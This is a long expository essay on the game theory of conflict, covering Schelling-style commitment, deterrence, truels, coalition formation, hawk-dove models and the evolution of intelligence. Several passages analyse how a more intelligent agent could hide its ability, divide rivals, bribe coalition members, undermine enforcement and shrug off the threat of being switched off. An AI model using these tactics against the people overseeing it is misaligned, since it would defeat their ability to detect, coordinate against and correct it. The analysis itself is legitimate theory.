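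A very unequal balance of power can also lead to war. In Debs's model, the stronger side may make an aggressive demand because it hopes to crush its opponent and never have to concede anything again. The weaker side may resist, hoping to survive the first battle, after which the stronger side may be reluctant to fight a long war. Debs opens with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities and most analysts expected a quick victory.

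### Chicken and the power to bind oneself

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves alone pays the other £10, nobody pays if both swerve, and a crash costs each of them £1,000. If a driver thinks the other will go straight with probability q, her expected payoff in pounds is 10 − 1,010q if she goes straight and −10q if she swerves, so she should swerve whenever q is above 1%.

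In a game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If a driver knows that his more intelligent opponent will swerve when she expects him not to, he only has to seem slightly mad to win. If he locks his steering wheel in place and she sees him do it, her best option is to swerve, however intelligent she is. If she were too drunk to notice, he would have good reason not to lock it, because locking it would not make her swerve and would leave him unable to.

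In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) considered who backs up when two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. He argued that being more intelligent, richer or stronger is often a disadvantage in bargaining. A man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot". An agent known to respond sensibly to threats is also easier to exploit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which reprints the essay, Schelling adds that threats often fail to control madmen and small children.

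A sane agent can also make itself unable to back down. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding $5,000 bet that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, so the seller can see that he won't do it. A government can do something similar by getting its parliament to pass a law that nobody can change before the negotiations end. If such a law stopped the small country from accepting less than £34 million of the island's value, the large country would have to choose between £66 million in peace and a war worth £65 million, and a sensible government would choose peace.

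A more intelligent agent may be better at using these tactics and at defeating them. It may find a way to bind itself that nobody else has thought of, or recognise that another agent is faking the desperation that makes its threat believable. Schelling points out that if a buyer has bet a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An agent that bargains with many others can also say that if it gave in to one, it would have to give in to all of them. This makes its refusal more believable, because its reputation is worth more than any single deal.

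These abilities may not be enough. Schelling argues that if anyone could make a binding commitment just by announcing it, the first firm offer would win, whoever made it. A faster agent would then have an advantage, but only if the other side learned of its commitment before making its own. Two sides bargaining by letter might both commit to incompatible demands before either letter arrived. Schelling also thinks a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. An agent known for getting out of difficult situations would have particular trouble convincing others that it had left itself no way out.

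Greater potential damage may not discourage agents from committing themselves to conflict. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) studies a model in which either side can challenge the status quo by committing itself to a conflict unless the other gives way. In the model, making conflict more damaging makes both sides more aggressive, because challenges become more profitable. This result depends on the particular model.

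### Where deterrence ends

A defender can retaliate only if it survives the attack with enough strength to do so. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. The threat of revenge protects neither of them, even if they expect to live in the same town for another forty years, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

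A smaller advantage to striking first can rule out a stable peace. Suppose the large country would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first, but only 0.6 if the small country did. Striking first is then worth 95 − 15 = £80 million to the large country and 40 − 15 = £25 million to the small one. These sum to £105 million, but the countries have only £100 million to divide, so under any division at least one would gain more by attacking.

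The attacker must also be able to see that retaliation will follow, and the defender must know whom to retaliate against. A bank clerk who steals a penny from each of a million accounts gains £10,000. He may be terrified of prison, but the law won't deter him if he is confident that nobody will notice. An agent that is good at hiding its actions, or making someone else look responsible, can keep the gains from an attack and avoid the retaliation that would have deterred it.

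Even retaliation that is sure to follow deters an attacker only if it harms something the attacker cares about. Fearon mentions leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he leaves them out of his model. A threat to destroy the large country's cities will have little effect on a ruler who doesn't care about the people in them. A fine won't deter an agent that has no further use for money, and the threat of being switched off may not deter one that values only what will happen afterwards.

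The agent must also expect to be better off if it holds back. Schelling observes that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it implies a promise to spare him if he complies. If the rising country believes its neighbour will attack today whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to restrain itself.

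## Theory of contests among three or more agents

A more skilful agent usually does better against a single rival. With two or more rivals this can change, because each agent can choose whom to attack. The taxi newcomer lost little by facing many separate rivals for the airport because they could only lobby for themselves, not against her in particular.

### A three-way duel

Ada, Ben and Cleo each want to be the last one alive. Ada never misses, Ben hits his target 80% of the time and Cleo 50%. They all fire at the same moment, and any survivors keep firing until at most one is left. The game theorist Martin Shubik called this kind of game a truel.

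Suppose Ada aims at Ben, her more dangerous rival, while Ben and Cleo both aim at Ada. Ada kills Ben, and survives the first round only if Ben and Cleo both miss, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Cleo survives the round because nobody aims at her. If Ada is still alive, she and Cleo then fire at each other. Ada kills Cleo, who misses half the time. Ada therefore survives the whole game with probability 0.05, Ben with probability 0 and Cleo with probability 0.9. The remaining probability, 0.05, is that everyone dies.

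Ben dies whatever he does, and neither Ada nor Cleo can do better by changing target. If Ada aimed at Cleo, she would have to face Ben in the second round, and her chance would fall to 0.02. If Cleo aimed at Ben, Ada would survive the first round more often and then kill Cleo, whose chance would fall to 0.8.

This makes the example weaker than it looks. Ben will die whichever target he chooses, so he could just as well aim at Cleo. Ada would then survive 45% of the time and Cleo only 10%, and again nobody could gain by changing target. If Ada missed one shot in a hundred, Ben would prefer to aim at Cleo, because Cleo might kill Ada at the same moment and leave him the winner. In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) found many cases that, unlike this one, have only one equilibrium, in which the worst shot is the most likely to survive.

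Now suppose that Ada can draw faster than the others.

| Shots Ada fires before anyone can answer | Her chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 100% |

With one early shot, she kills Ben and then has an even chance against Cleo. With two, she kills them both, so their choice of target no longer matters. Her accuracy is the same in every row, so speed alone determines whether her superiority gets her killed or keeps her safe. She also needs surprise, because if Ben and Cleo find out how fast she is and each fire at her before she draws, she survives only 10% of the time.

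### How the rules change the result

The best shot's disadvantage is easier to establish when people fire one at a time. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* studies a version in which a random draw decides who fires next. In the only equilibrium with the same three accuracies, everyone aims at their strongest opponent. Ada survives 29.0% of the time, Ben 34.8% and Cleo 36.2%, the reverse of their order of skill. Ben now has a good reason to aim at Ada, because he may well fire before she does and would rather face Cleo afterwards.

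How much better Ada is than the others matters a great deal. Shubik's formula, which Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, uses, gives her chance of winning as

a²/((a + b + c)(a + c))

where a, b and c are the accuracies of Ada, Ben and Cleo. The table shows what happens if Ada's accuracy stays at 100% and the others get worse.

| Ben's accuracy | Cleo's accuracy | Ada wins | Ben wins | Cleo wins |
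|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| 40% | 25% | 48.5% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| 8% | 5% | 84.3% | 7.1% | 8.6% |

Both rivals aim at Ada in every row. This makes her the least likely to win when she is only a little more accurate than they are, but being their shared target hardly matters when she is more than ten times as accurate. Amengual and Toral also imagined a league in which players of every accuracy meet in all possible groups of three. Players who never miss win most often, because they usually meet opponents much worse than themselves.

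Extra opponents hurt the best shot's chances because they all aim at that player. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the most accurate players were the most likely to die first. Being everyone's first target does less harm to the best player if a hit converts the target to the shooter's side instead of killing him. In that version, which Amengual and Toral use to model how opinions spread, Ada's opinion wins 38.6% of the time, Ben's 37.8% and Cleo's 23.4%.

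A fixed order of fire can help the weakest player even more if she is allowed to miss on purpose. Ferguson gives an example with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%, where the players draw lots for their place in the order. The worst shot fires into the ground until one of the others is dead, and then gets the first shot at the survivor. She wins 48% of the time, the best shot 33% and the middle shot 19%.

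Ferguson also asked what accuracy players would choose if they could have any they liked. They choose in turn, knowing the earlier choices, and then play the version with a random order of fire. The first player chooses 50% and the second 100%. The third could choose to be almost perfect but does better by choosing just under 50%, and wins five times in twelve, compared with one time in three for the perfect shot.

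Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams compared many versions of the three-person duel in "The Truel" (1997), which *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises. If three people who never miss have one bullet each and fire in a fixed order, the first should fire into the air. He is then no threat to anyone, so the second shoots the third, and two people survive. If the first shot one of the others instead, the remaining one would shoot him. With unlimited bullets, each could kill either rival at will, but nobody wants to fire first because the remaining rival would then shoot him.

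Kilgour and Brams found that small changes in the rules, such as the number of rounds, can completely change the best strategy. But they considered some findings robust, including that the best marksman is in a weak position and that pacts are fragile.

Even the first of these has exceptions. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the strongest player is the most likely to survive. The two stronger players take their turns before the weakest, and everyone gets nothing if all three hold their fire in turn. Both stronger players pass, which forces the weakest to shoot at one of them, chosen at random, and the strongest benefits whenever the weakest hits the middle player. The same game also has the usual equilibrium in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, so the rules alone don't determine who has the advantage.

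### Three gladiators

Strength can also be a disadvantage when fighting uses it up. Three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. They take turns, and each must fight someone on his turn. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had. Whoever wins the first fight is left with a strength of at most 2, so he loses to the third gladiator, who has at least 3. If the strongest gladiator moves first, he is certain to die, but he can choose which of the others wins.

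He would be safe if his strength were above 7, the combined strength of the other two, because he could then fight them one after the other and survive.

The sociologist Theodore Caplow used the same threshold in his 1956 theory of triads, or groups of three people. He assumed that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger person controls a weaker one, and that allies add their strengths together. If one person is stronger than the other two combined, no coalition forms, because the other two can't win and the strongest doesn't need help.

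If three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two together can control the third. Caplow predicted that 3 would always be in the coalition, with either 4 or 5 as partner, because 4 has nothing to gain from joining 5. He already controls 3, and 5 would control him. The weakest person is therefore the only one sure of a place on the winning side. Shenoy (1978) later restated the theory mathematically in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, along with a rival theory by William Gamson. Gamson assumed that allies divide their winnings in proportion to what they contribute. On that assumption, 3 would get three-eighths of the prize by joining 5 but three-sevenths by joining 4, and 4 also does better with 3 than with 5. The two weaker people therefore combine against the strongest.

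The strongest can respond by offering 3 half the prize. 4 can then offer 3 a little more, and so on. Whenever two people split the whole prize, the person left out can offer the partner with the smaller share a better deal and still gain. This can break up any coalition, including one that the strongest person has joined.

A coalition may also fail to form because a member expects his partner to turn on him afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin considered a junta of three whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, so that none has more power than the other two together. If the two weaker members got rid of the strongest, the stronger of them could then get rid of the other. The weakest member foresees this and refuses to join. For the same reason, neither of the weaker members will join the strongest against the other. All three stay in power. The strongest member is safe,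 but he can't get rid of anyone either.

### What a coalition against the strongest needs

Several agents can stop one that none of them could stop alone only if they notice the threat in time, agree about who poses it, trust one another, supply the resources to fight and survive the first attack. A more intelligent agent could try to prevent any of these.

A more capable agent can hide its ability. Suppose Ben and Cleo think that Ada is a worse shot than either of them, and the order of fire is random. They aim at each other, which raises Ada's chance of winning from 29% to 63%, according to Amengual and Toral's figures. Her first shot reveals her skill, but it also kills Ben, so Cleo has no one left to team up with. *How Trump Triumphed* (Castanheira, Huck and colleagues, 2020) uses a truel to explain how a candidate can win a primary when his rivals expect him to ruin his own campaign.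 They think he isn't worth attacking, so they attack each other.

*Kinnaird's truels* points out that someone who feigns incompetence has to do it whenever anyone is watching, and so loses much of the benefit of being competent. For example, Ada can't win shooting competitions while she pretends to be a poor shot. An agent that needs other people's money or cooperation to grow stronger may have to show them some of what it can do, and a sudden gain in strength that nobody can explain is suspicious.

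If the others do see that someone is dangerous, they may disagree about who it is. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) studied three perfect shots who fire in a fixed order for a known number of rounds. Each wants above all to survive, then to have as few rivals left as possible, and finally to be rid of the rival he dislikes more. If there are at least two rounds, exactly one person survives. When two of them dislike each other more than they dislike the third, the third survives, although he is no more skilled than they are.

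An intelligent agent could try to put itself in that position by giving each rival reasons to fear the other. Some of the reasons might be true. The tactic works best when the rivals can't talk to each other, because if they compared what the agent had told them, they might discover what it is doing.

Rulers have used similar methods against their own subordinates and citizens. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes dictators who appoint loyal people to jobs that require competence, and who restrict the press even though this makes their officials less efficient. These measures help a ruler survive coups and revolts, but they make his administration worse. A coalition that never forms can still limit what he obtains, because he gives up resources to prevent it.

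### Bribes, trust and the cost of opposition

Ada can also try to buy Cleo's help. Suppose Cleo agrees to aim at Ben instead of Ada in the version with a random order of fire. According to Amengual and Toral's figures, Ada's chance of winning rises from 29.0% to 43.5%, while Cleo's falls only from 36.2% to 35.1%. If the winner gets £1 million, the change is worth £145,000 to Ada and costs Cleo £11,000. Both would be better off if Ada paid Cleo £20,000 to agree.

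Ben would lose £134,000, so if he hears about the offer, he has reason to make a better one. The prize is fixed, so Ada gains exactly what the other two lose between them. Ben can therefore keep raising his offer until Ada has to pay Cleo the whole £145,000 to win her over. Bribing a member of a coalition is cheap only if the others don't find out or can't make a counteroffer. Ada also needs some assurance that Cleo won't take the money and shoot her anyway.

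Members of a coalition have the same difficulty with each other. Bossert and colleagues found that it is never an equilibrium for all three players to hold their fire throughout the game. In the version where players act simultaneously, all three could survive by agreeing not to shoot, but only if someone can enforce the agreement. A court or a shared command might do this for a coalition. A clever opponent would therefore benefit from attacking whatever enforces its rivals' promises, or from reminding the weaker ally what the stronger one could do to it after they win.

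The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that even allies who trust each other may leave the fighting to someone else. Suppose the taxi newcomer applies to run a night service, which would take £20,000 in profit from each of nine small firms and £100,000 from one large firm. Every £5,000 the firms spend on lawyers reduces her chance of approval by ten percentage points. A small firm that spends £5,000 saves itself only £2,000 on average, so no small firm pays, although the spending would save the ten firms £28,000 in total.

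The large firm gains £10,000 from every £5,000 it spends. It will spend £50,000 to make sure she fails, and the small firms will be saved without paying anything. Olson thought this was common, and called it the exploitation of the great by the small.

But a coalition that depends on one member is easy to break. The large firm spends £50,000 on fighting to save £100,000, a net gain of £50,000, so it will stand aside for any payment above that. If the newcomer pays it £60,000, nobody opposes her, and she takes £280,000 in profit from the ten firms. The small firms could prevent this by signing a contract that obliges each of them to pay its share as long as the others do, but she would then have reason to act before they finished drafting it.

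She could also join her rivals. In Caplow's triads, the strongest person may ally with the weakest against the one in between, and remains the strongest afterwards. Inside a coalition, she could learn its plans, turn it against someone else and make herself too useful to expel. But the others may not let her in. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* explains that a coalition already strong enough to win has reason to refuse new members, because each would take a share of the benefits.

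### Surviving the first blow

An agent that strikes first may not need to divide its rivals. Ada needed only two shots to be safe from Ben and Cleo. Against ten rivals she would need ten. If each shot had a 90% chance of hitting, she would kill all ten only 35% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, she would need an accuracy of about 99.5%.

This calculation assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. If all ten rivals relied on the same power station, one shot at it might be enough. A more intelligent agent would be better at finding such a weakness, so a coalition is safer if its members depend on different things and keep some of their strength where nobody else can find it.

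If an agent attacks first and several rivals survive, the attack may also unite them in the coalition it was meant to prevent. The survivors now know that the agent is dangerous and that it threatens all of them. Each also has less reason to leave the fighting to the others, because fewer others remain.

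## Evolutionary models of fighting and cleverness

Ada, Ben and Cleo each decided whom to shoot by working out what the others would do. Spiders can't reason like that, yet they compete for webs and often settle these contests without a serious fight. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to animals by dropping the assumption that players are rational. Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that in this theory "natural selection replaces reason". An animal inherits its strategy, and strategies that lead to more surviving offspring become more common.

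The payoffs in these models are therefore numbers of offspring. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, points out that this avoids a difficulty in analysing human conflicts, where money and injury are hard to put on the same scale. For an animal, a meal and a broken leg both change how many young it will raise. But even if the animals using a strategy win every contest they enter, the strategy can still disappear if they leave fewer young than other animals do.

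### Hawks and doves

Suppose two animals want a territory that would let its owner raise 4 extra young. A "hawk" attacks, and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury that makes it raise 10 fewer young. A "dove" only displays, and leaves if its opponent attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3 extra young. Two doves are also equally likely to get the territory, but neither risks injury, so each averages 2.

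| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 2 |

If every animal were a dove, they would average 2. But a single hawk among them would get 4 every time, so hawks would spread and meet each other more often. If a fraction h of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages −3h + 4(1 − h) and a dove averages 2(1 − h). Both averages equal 1.2 when h is 40%. Above 40%, hawks do worse than doves and become rarer. At 40%, two hawks meet in only 16% of contests, but the population loses 40% of the territories' value to the resulting injuries.

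Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, no rare mutant can do better. A strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, either I gets more against I than J does, or the two get the same against I and I gets more against J than J gets against itself. Always attacking fails this test, because a dove, which never attacks, gets 0 among hawks, which always attack and get −3 against each other. Attacking 40% of the time passes the test.

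The number of other hawks is the main limit on a hawk's success. This limit applies even if no animal recognises a threat or organises a defence. More dangerous weapons make it stricter. If an injury meant 20 fewer young instead of 10, only 20% of the animals would be hawks and the average payoff would rise to 1.6.

Maynard Smith and Price also considered "retaliators", which display but fight back if attacked. Retaliators get 2 against each other, while a hawk among them gets −3, so hawks can't spread. Unlike the small country in the dispute over the island, a retaliator doesn't have to convince its opponent that it will fight, because its response is inherited and it can't reconsider when attacked. But Maynard Smith and Parker report that the same set of strategies has another stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack but run away from anyone who fights back. Which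 outcome evolves depends on how the animals' ancestors behaved.

### Fighting ability and dominance

In the hawk-dove model, all animals are equally good at fighting. In 1974, the biologist Geoff Parker added differences in fighting ability, which he called resource holding potential. If winning is worth 4, losing is worth −10 and leaving is worth 0, an animal with a probability x of winning should fight an opponent that is certain to fight back only if 4x − 10(1 − x) is above 0. This requires x to be above 10/14, or about 71%.

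If neither animal has a 71% chance of winning, each should leave if it expects the other to stay. Suppose an intruder would win 60% of the time. Its expected payoff from fighting is −1.6, so it should leave if the owner always defends its territory, even though the owner is weaker. A population in which owners stay and intruders leave is stable, and Maynard Smith thought there was little doubt that ownership settles many contests between animals.

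Ownership no longer protects the weaker animal when the gap is large. An intruder with an 80% chance of winning can expect to gain 1.2 young on average, even against a determined owner. The owner can expect to lose 7.2, so it should give way. How large the gap can be before the convention fails also depends on the value of the territory. If the territory were worth 10 young, any intruder with a better than even chance of winning would have reason to fight.

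An animal might assess more than its chance of winning. In *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, Parker (2019) restates his original rule, which compares how much each animal values the prize with how fast its losses from fighting build up. An animal that values the prize at 4 and loses 1 a minute can fight for four minutes before its losses exceed the prize's value. A rival that values the prize at 6 but loses 2 a minute can last only three minutes, so it should withdraw at once, even though it values the prize more.

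Animals often have to find out who is stronger. Maynard Smith describes funnel-web spiders that vibrate the web early in a fight. This reveals any difference in their weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser can make it the winner. Maynard Smith and Parker worked out how long two rams should fight if they can learn who is stronger only by butting heads, and each lost round harms the loser more than the one before. If the stronger ram wins at least 95% of rounds, the loser of the first round should give up. If it wins 70%, the weaker ram should persist until it has lost the third round. If the rams are equal, most should be prepared to go on for four rounds.

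Dominance develops if the same animals keep meeting and remember who won. An animal that wins 80% of fights against a neighbour gets the territory every time, because the neighbour does better by conceding than by fighting. Most serious fights should be between animals that are closely matched or have not yet met.

A dominant animal can still take too much. If the neighbour would starve without the territory, and so lose 8 young by leaving, its best option is to fight, because it would then expect to lose only 7.2. The dominant animal would then expect to gain only 1.2 young instead of 4, so it would do better to leave its neighbour enough to live on.

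An animal could also win by looking stronger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a mane or crest that makes an animal look larger will spread if rivals can't detect the bluff and the mane takes fewer resources than real growth. If animals can evolve to see through the bluff, they expected most populations to end up responding to real strength. But they found that a bluff can sometimes persist even though animals could detect it, and that this is more likely where fights can cause serious injury. An animal that recognises that its impressive rival is no stronger will sometimes attack a rival that is willing to fight, when a more gullible animal would have left unhurt. If this knowledge helps as often as it hurts, it is beneficial overall only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. Here the harm is two and a half times the value of the prize, so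 the animals that are easier to fool do better.

### When simple players survive

Game theorists usually assume that players reason perfectly. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991; journal version 1993), Stahl asked whether evolution would produce such players. In his model, "dumb" players always make the same move. Smart players are divided into levels, and those at each level can predict everyone at lower levels but not each other. They all play the same game repeatedly, and players who earn more leave more copies of themselves.

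Stahl found that if there is a highest level of reasoning, smart players never drive out all the dumb ones. Dumb players who make the wrong move may die out, but those who make the right one survive, because "being right is just as good as being smart". A driver in Britain who keeps left out of habit is as safe as one who works out each morning which side the others will choose. If working it out takes any effort, the habitual driver does better.

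*Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) also found that less sophisticated players can coexist with more sophisticated ones. In the hawk-dove game, for example, a player who thinks one step ahead expects others to choose at random. That player can expect a payoff of 0.5 from attacking and 1 from displaying, and so displays. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects everyone to display, and so attacks. A player who thinks three steps ahead expects everyone to attack, and so displays. If 60% of the population think one step ahead and 40% think two, both groups average a payoff of 1.2. A three-step thinker also gets 1.2, because the extra reasoning leads to the same choice the one-step thinkers make.

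In other games, players do best by reasoning one step further than their opponents. Suppose an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to claim a whole number of pounds from £2 to £100. If the claims differ, the airline pays both travellers the lower amount, plus £2 for the one who claimed less and minus £2 for the other. A traveller who expects the other to claim at random should claim about £96. One who expects a claim of £96 should claim £95, and so on. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, shows that only the most sophisticated players survive in this game, as long as players can't tell how sophisticated their opponents are.

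If players can recognise each other's type, simpler types may survive in this game too. Mohlin assumes that two players who recognise each other as equals play an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in this game has both claiming £2. Each type therefore does badly against itself and does better when it is rare.

Poor reasoning can even be an advantage. In the centipede game, perfect reasoners stop on the first turn and take £2, although both players could earn far more by continuing. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues let reasoning strategies evolve in this game. Players who reasoned only a limited number of steps did well, provided they sometimes made mistakes and continuing offered larger gains.

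### Why new situations favour sophistication

British drivers can rely on habit because they always drive on the left. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2014) studied players who keep meeting new situations. They contrast two explanations for a trick that vervet monkeys sometimes use. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side may give the leopard alarm call, and everyone runs away. A naive monkey might have made the call by accident once, found that it helped, and repeated it in later fights. A sophisticated monkey would know that the others fear leopards, and could use this knowledge in new situations.

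In the simplest version of Robalino and Robson's model, one player chooses between two moves, then a second player does the same, so the game can end in four ways. Chance determines which outcome goes with each ending, and new outcomes appear over time. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 different games, and a naive player has to learn the right move in each. A sophisticated player only has to learn which outcome the other player prefers in each of the 190 possible pairs.

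Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players who use this knowledge well eventually take over, even if sophistication puts them at a small disadvantage in every game. This requires new outcomes to arrive at an intermediate rate. In the version with two moves, the number of games played before the next new outcome must grow faster than the number of outcomes but more slowly than the cube of that number. If new outcomes arrive too slowly, naive players have time to learn most of the games, and may do better because they avoid the disadvantage of sophistication. If new outcomes arrive too quickly, even sophisticated players can't learn what others want.

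*Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports a similar advantage in simulated tournaments, where simple rules such as copying an opponent's last move did very badly once the games varied.

These results are compatible with Stahl's, because his dumb players survive in a game that stays the same. Simple agents can compete with a cleverer one if selection or experience has already given them the right response. They are much less likely to have the right response if the cleverer agent can keep creating situations they have never faced, and an agent that understands its rivals has a reason to do this.

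### Extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can beat every opponent and still fail to spread. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get £3 each, and if both defect, they get £1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing.

In 2012, the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can force a link between his own long-run earnings and his opponent's. One of their strategies ensures that the player's earnings above £1 a round are three times his opponent's earnings above £1. The player bases each move only on the result of the last round. He cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only he did, and 7/26 if only his opponent did, and he always defects if both defected.

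The opponent's best reply to this extortioner is to cooperate every time, which earns the opponent an average of £1.91 a round and the extortioner £3.73. Being more intelligent doesn't help the opponent if the extortioner never changes his strategy. Press and Dyson proved that a player who remembers the entire history of the game can do no better against him than one who remembers only the last round.

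If the extortioner is trying to learn which strategy earns him the most, an intelligent opponent can also defect until he offers better terms. This costs her 91p a round and him £2.73, so he may give in first. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Like Schelling's madman, an extortioner who can't learn is harder to resist.

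Extortioners do badly against each other. Each would have to earn three times as much above £1 as the other, which is possible only if neither earns anything above £1. A cooperator among them gets £1.91 while they get £1 from each other, so cooperators spread. In a population with only these two strategies, extortioners settle at 44% and everyone averages £2.52.

Other strategies can keep extortioners out. Tit-for-tat players cooperate at first and then copy their opponent's last move. Against an extortioner, they soon defect, and both players get £1 a round. But tit-for-tat players each get £3 a round when they play each other, so an extortioner who arrives among them falls far behind.

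In 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze simulated evolving populations and found that extortion was unstable. It could survive if extortioners recognised one another and treated each other differently from other players, but Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be brief because other players would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. The instability would not affect an extortioner that never has to meet copies of itself, so the result has little bearing on a single agent that doesn't reproduce, or whose copies cooperate with each other.

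### Why brains grew

Researchers use models of brain evolution to study why greater intelligence evolved despite its disadvantages. Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose (2006) modelled males who compete for mates using tricks that they invent or learn from others. At first, nobody is clever enough to learn anyone else's trick, so most tricks disappear when their inventors die. Once brains are good enough for tricks to spread, males with larger brains can remember more of them, and intelligence increases faster and faster. In their simulations, significant mental abilities evolved within 10,000 to 20,000 generations. The growth stopped when the disadvantages of a larger brain outweighed its advantage in winning mates.

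Cooperation can also favour intelligence. Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson (2012) evolved small artificial neural networks that played games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. Larger networks could make better decisions about when to cooperate. As strategies became more intelligent, opponents needed more intelligence too, which led to an arms race.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) concluded that competition between individuals had not been important for the evolution of human brain size. They modelled how a person divides energy between growing a brain, growing a body and having children, using measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs. In the model, a larger brain helps people acquire the skills to get more energy. People could face four types of challenge: getting energy from nature by themselves, getting it from nature together,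 competing for it as individuals, and competing for it as groups.

The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60% of the challenges were ecological, meaning that individuals faced nature alone, 30% were cooperative and 10% involved competition between groups. These percentages describe the mixture of challenges, not how much each one contributed to the brain's growth. But González-Forero and Gardner also concluded that ecological challenges drove the growth, perhaps with a lot of help from culture. The model shows that this mixture would have been enough, but it can't establish that our ancestors faced it.

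Intelligence may have helped our ancestors mainly by letting them get food without competing with each other for it. For example, a forager who learns to dig up roots that nobody else can find has no rivals for them. Other agents can limit what the forager gets only by learning to find the roots, taking them once they are dug up, or keeping the forager off the land.

### The Red Queen and the cost of thinking

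In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen named an evolutionary idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. If foxes become faster, only the faster rabbits survive, and their descendants are harder to catch. After thousands of generations, both species may be much faster than their ancestors, but the foxes catch no more rabbits than before.

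The same can happen with intelligence. When all travellers think one step ahead, they each claim £96 for their suitcases and get it. When they all think twenty steps ahead, they each claim and get £77, so everyone is £19 poorer and nobody has gained on anyone else. But a traveller who went back to claiming £96 while the others claimed £77 would get only £75, so nobody has a reason to go back alone. Similarly, the newcomer's chance of winning the airport depends on how many times better she is at lobbying than her rival, so it stays the same if both become ten times better.

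The Red Queen effect limits an agent only while its rivals can keep up. If foxes doubled their speed in a single generation, the rabbits might not survive long enough to evolve a response. Rivals can respond faster if they can copy each other, as the males in Gavrilets and Vose's model do, and each trick is worth less to its inventor once others have learned it. An agent can keep its lead if its rivals can neither copy its inventions nor counter them.

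The cost of intelligence also affects how far such a race goes, and the models make very different assumptions about it.

| Model | Cost of greater intelligence | What stops it spreading further |
|---|---|---|
| Stahl | None, or upkeep that rises with each rung | With upkeep, players above some rung die out |
| Mohlin | None | In hawk-dove, being too common |
| Robalino and Robson | None, or a small cost per game | Too little novelty or too much |
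| Gavrilets and Vose | Larger brains reduce survival | The cost exceeds the gain in mates |
| McNally, Brown and Jackson | A penalty that rises with the size of the network | The penalty exceeds the gain from better decisions |
| González-Forero and Gardner | Energy, based on measurements | The energy is worth more for growth or children |

Mohlin left out the biological drawbacks of cleverness to avoid speculating about them, and notes that including them would strengthen the case for simpler players. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and biologists have measured a drawback to better learning even in fruit flies.

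How far intelligence grows therefore depends on the resources it uses as well as on what rivals do. In the suitcase game, the first traveller to think one step further than everyone else gains only £1, so nobody would take the extra step if it cost £1.50. If it cost a penny, travellers would have reason to keep undercutting each other, and they would grow steadily more intelligent until they all claimed £2.

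## Experiments and field studies on animals

### Breeding flies and wasps to learn better

Most evolutionary models of intelligence assume that it has a disadvantage without measuring it. The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki measured one by breeding fruit flies that learned better than their ancestors. They gave adult flies an orange-flavoured jelly and a pineapple-flavoured jelly to lay eggs on, and added bitter quinine to one of them. A few hours later they offered fresh batches of both jellies without quinine. A fly that remembered which flavour had been bitter would lay its eggs on the other, and the researchers bred the next generation only from those eggs. They switched which flavour was bitter from one generation to the next, so no fly could succeed just by inheriting a taste for pineapple. After about 15 generations, the selected flies clearly avoided whichever flavour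 had been bitter.

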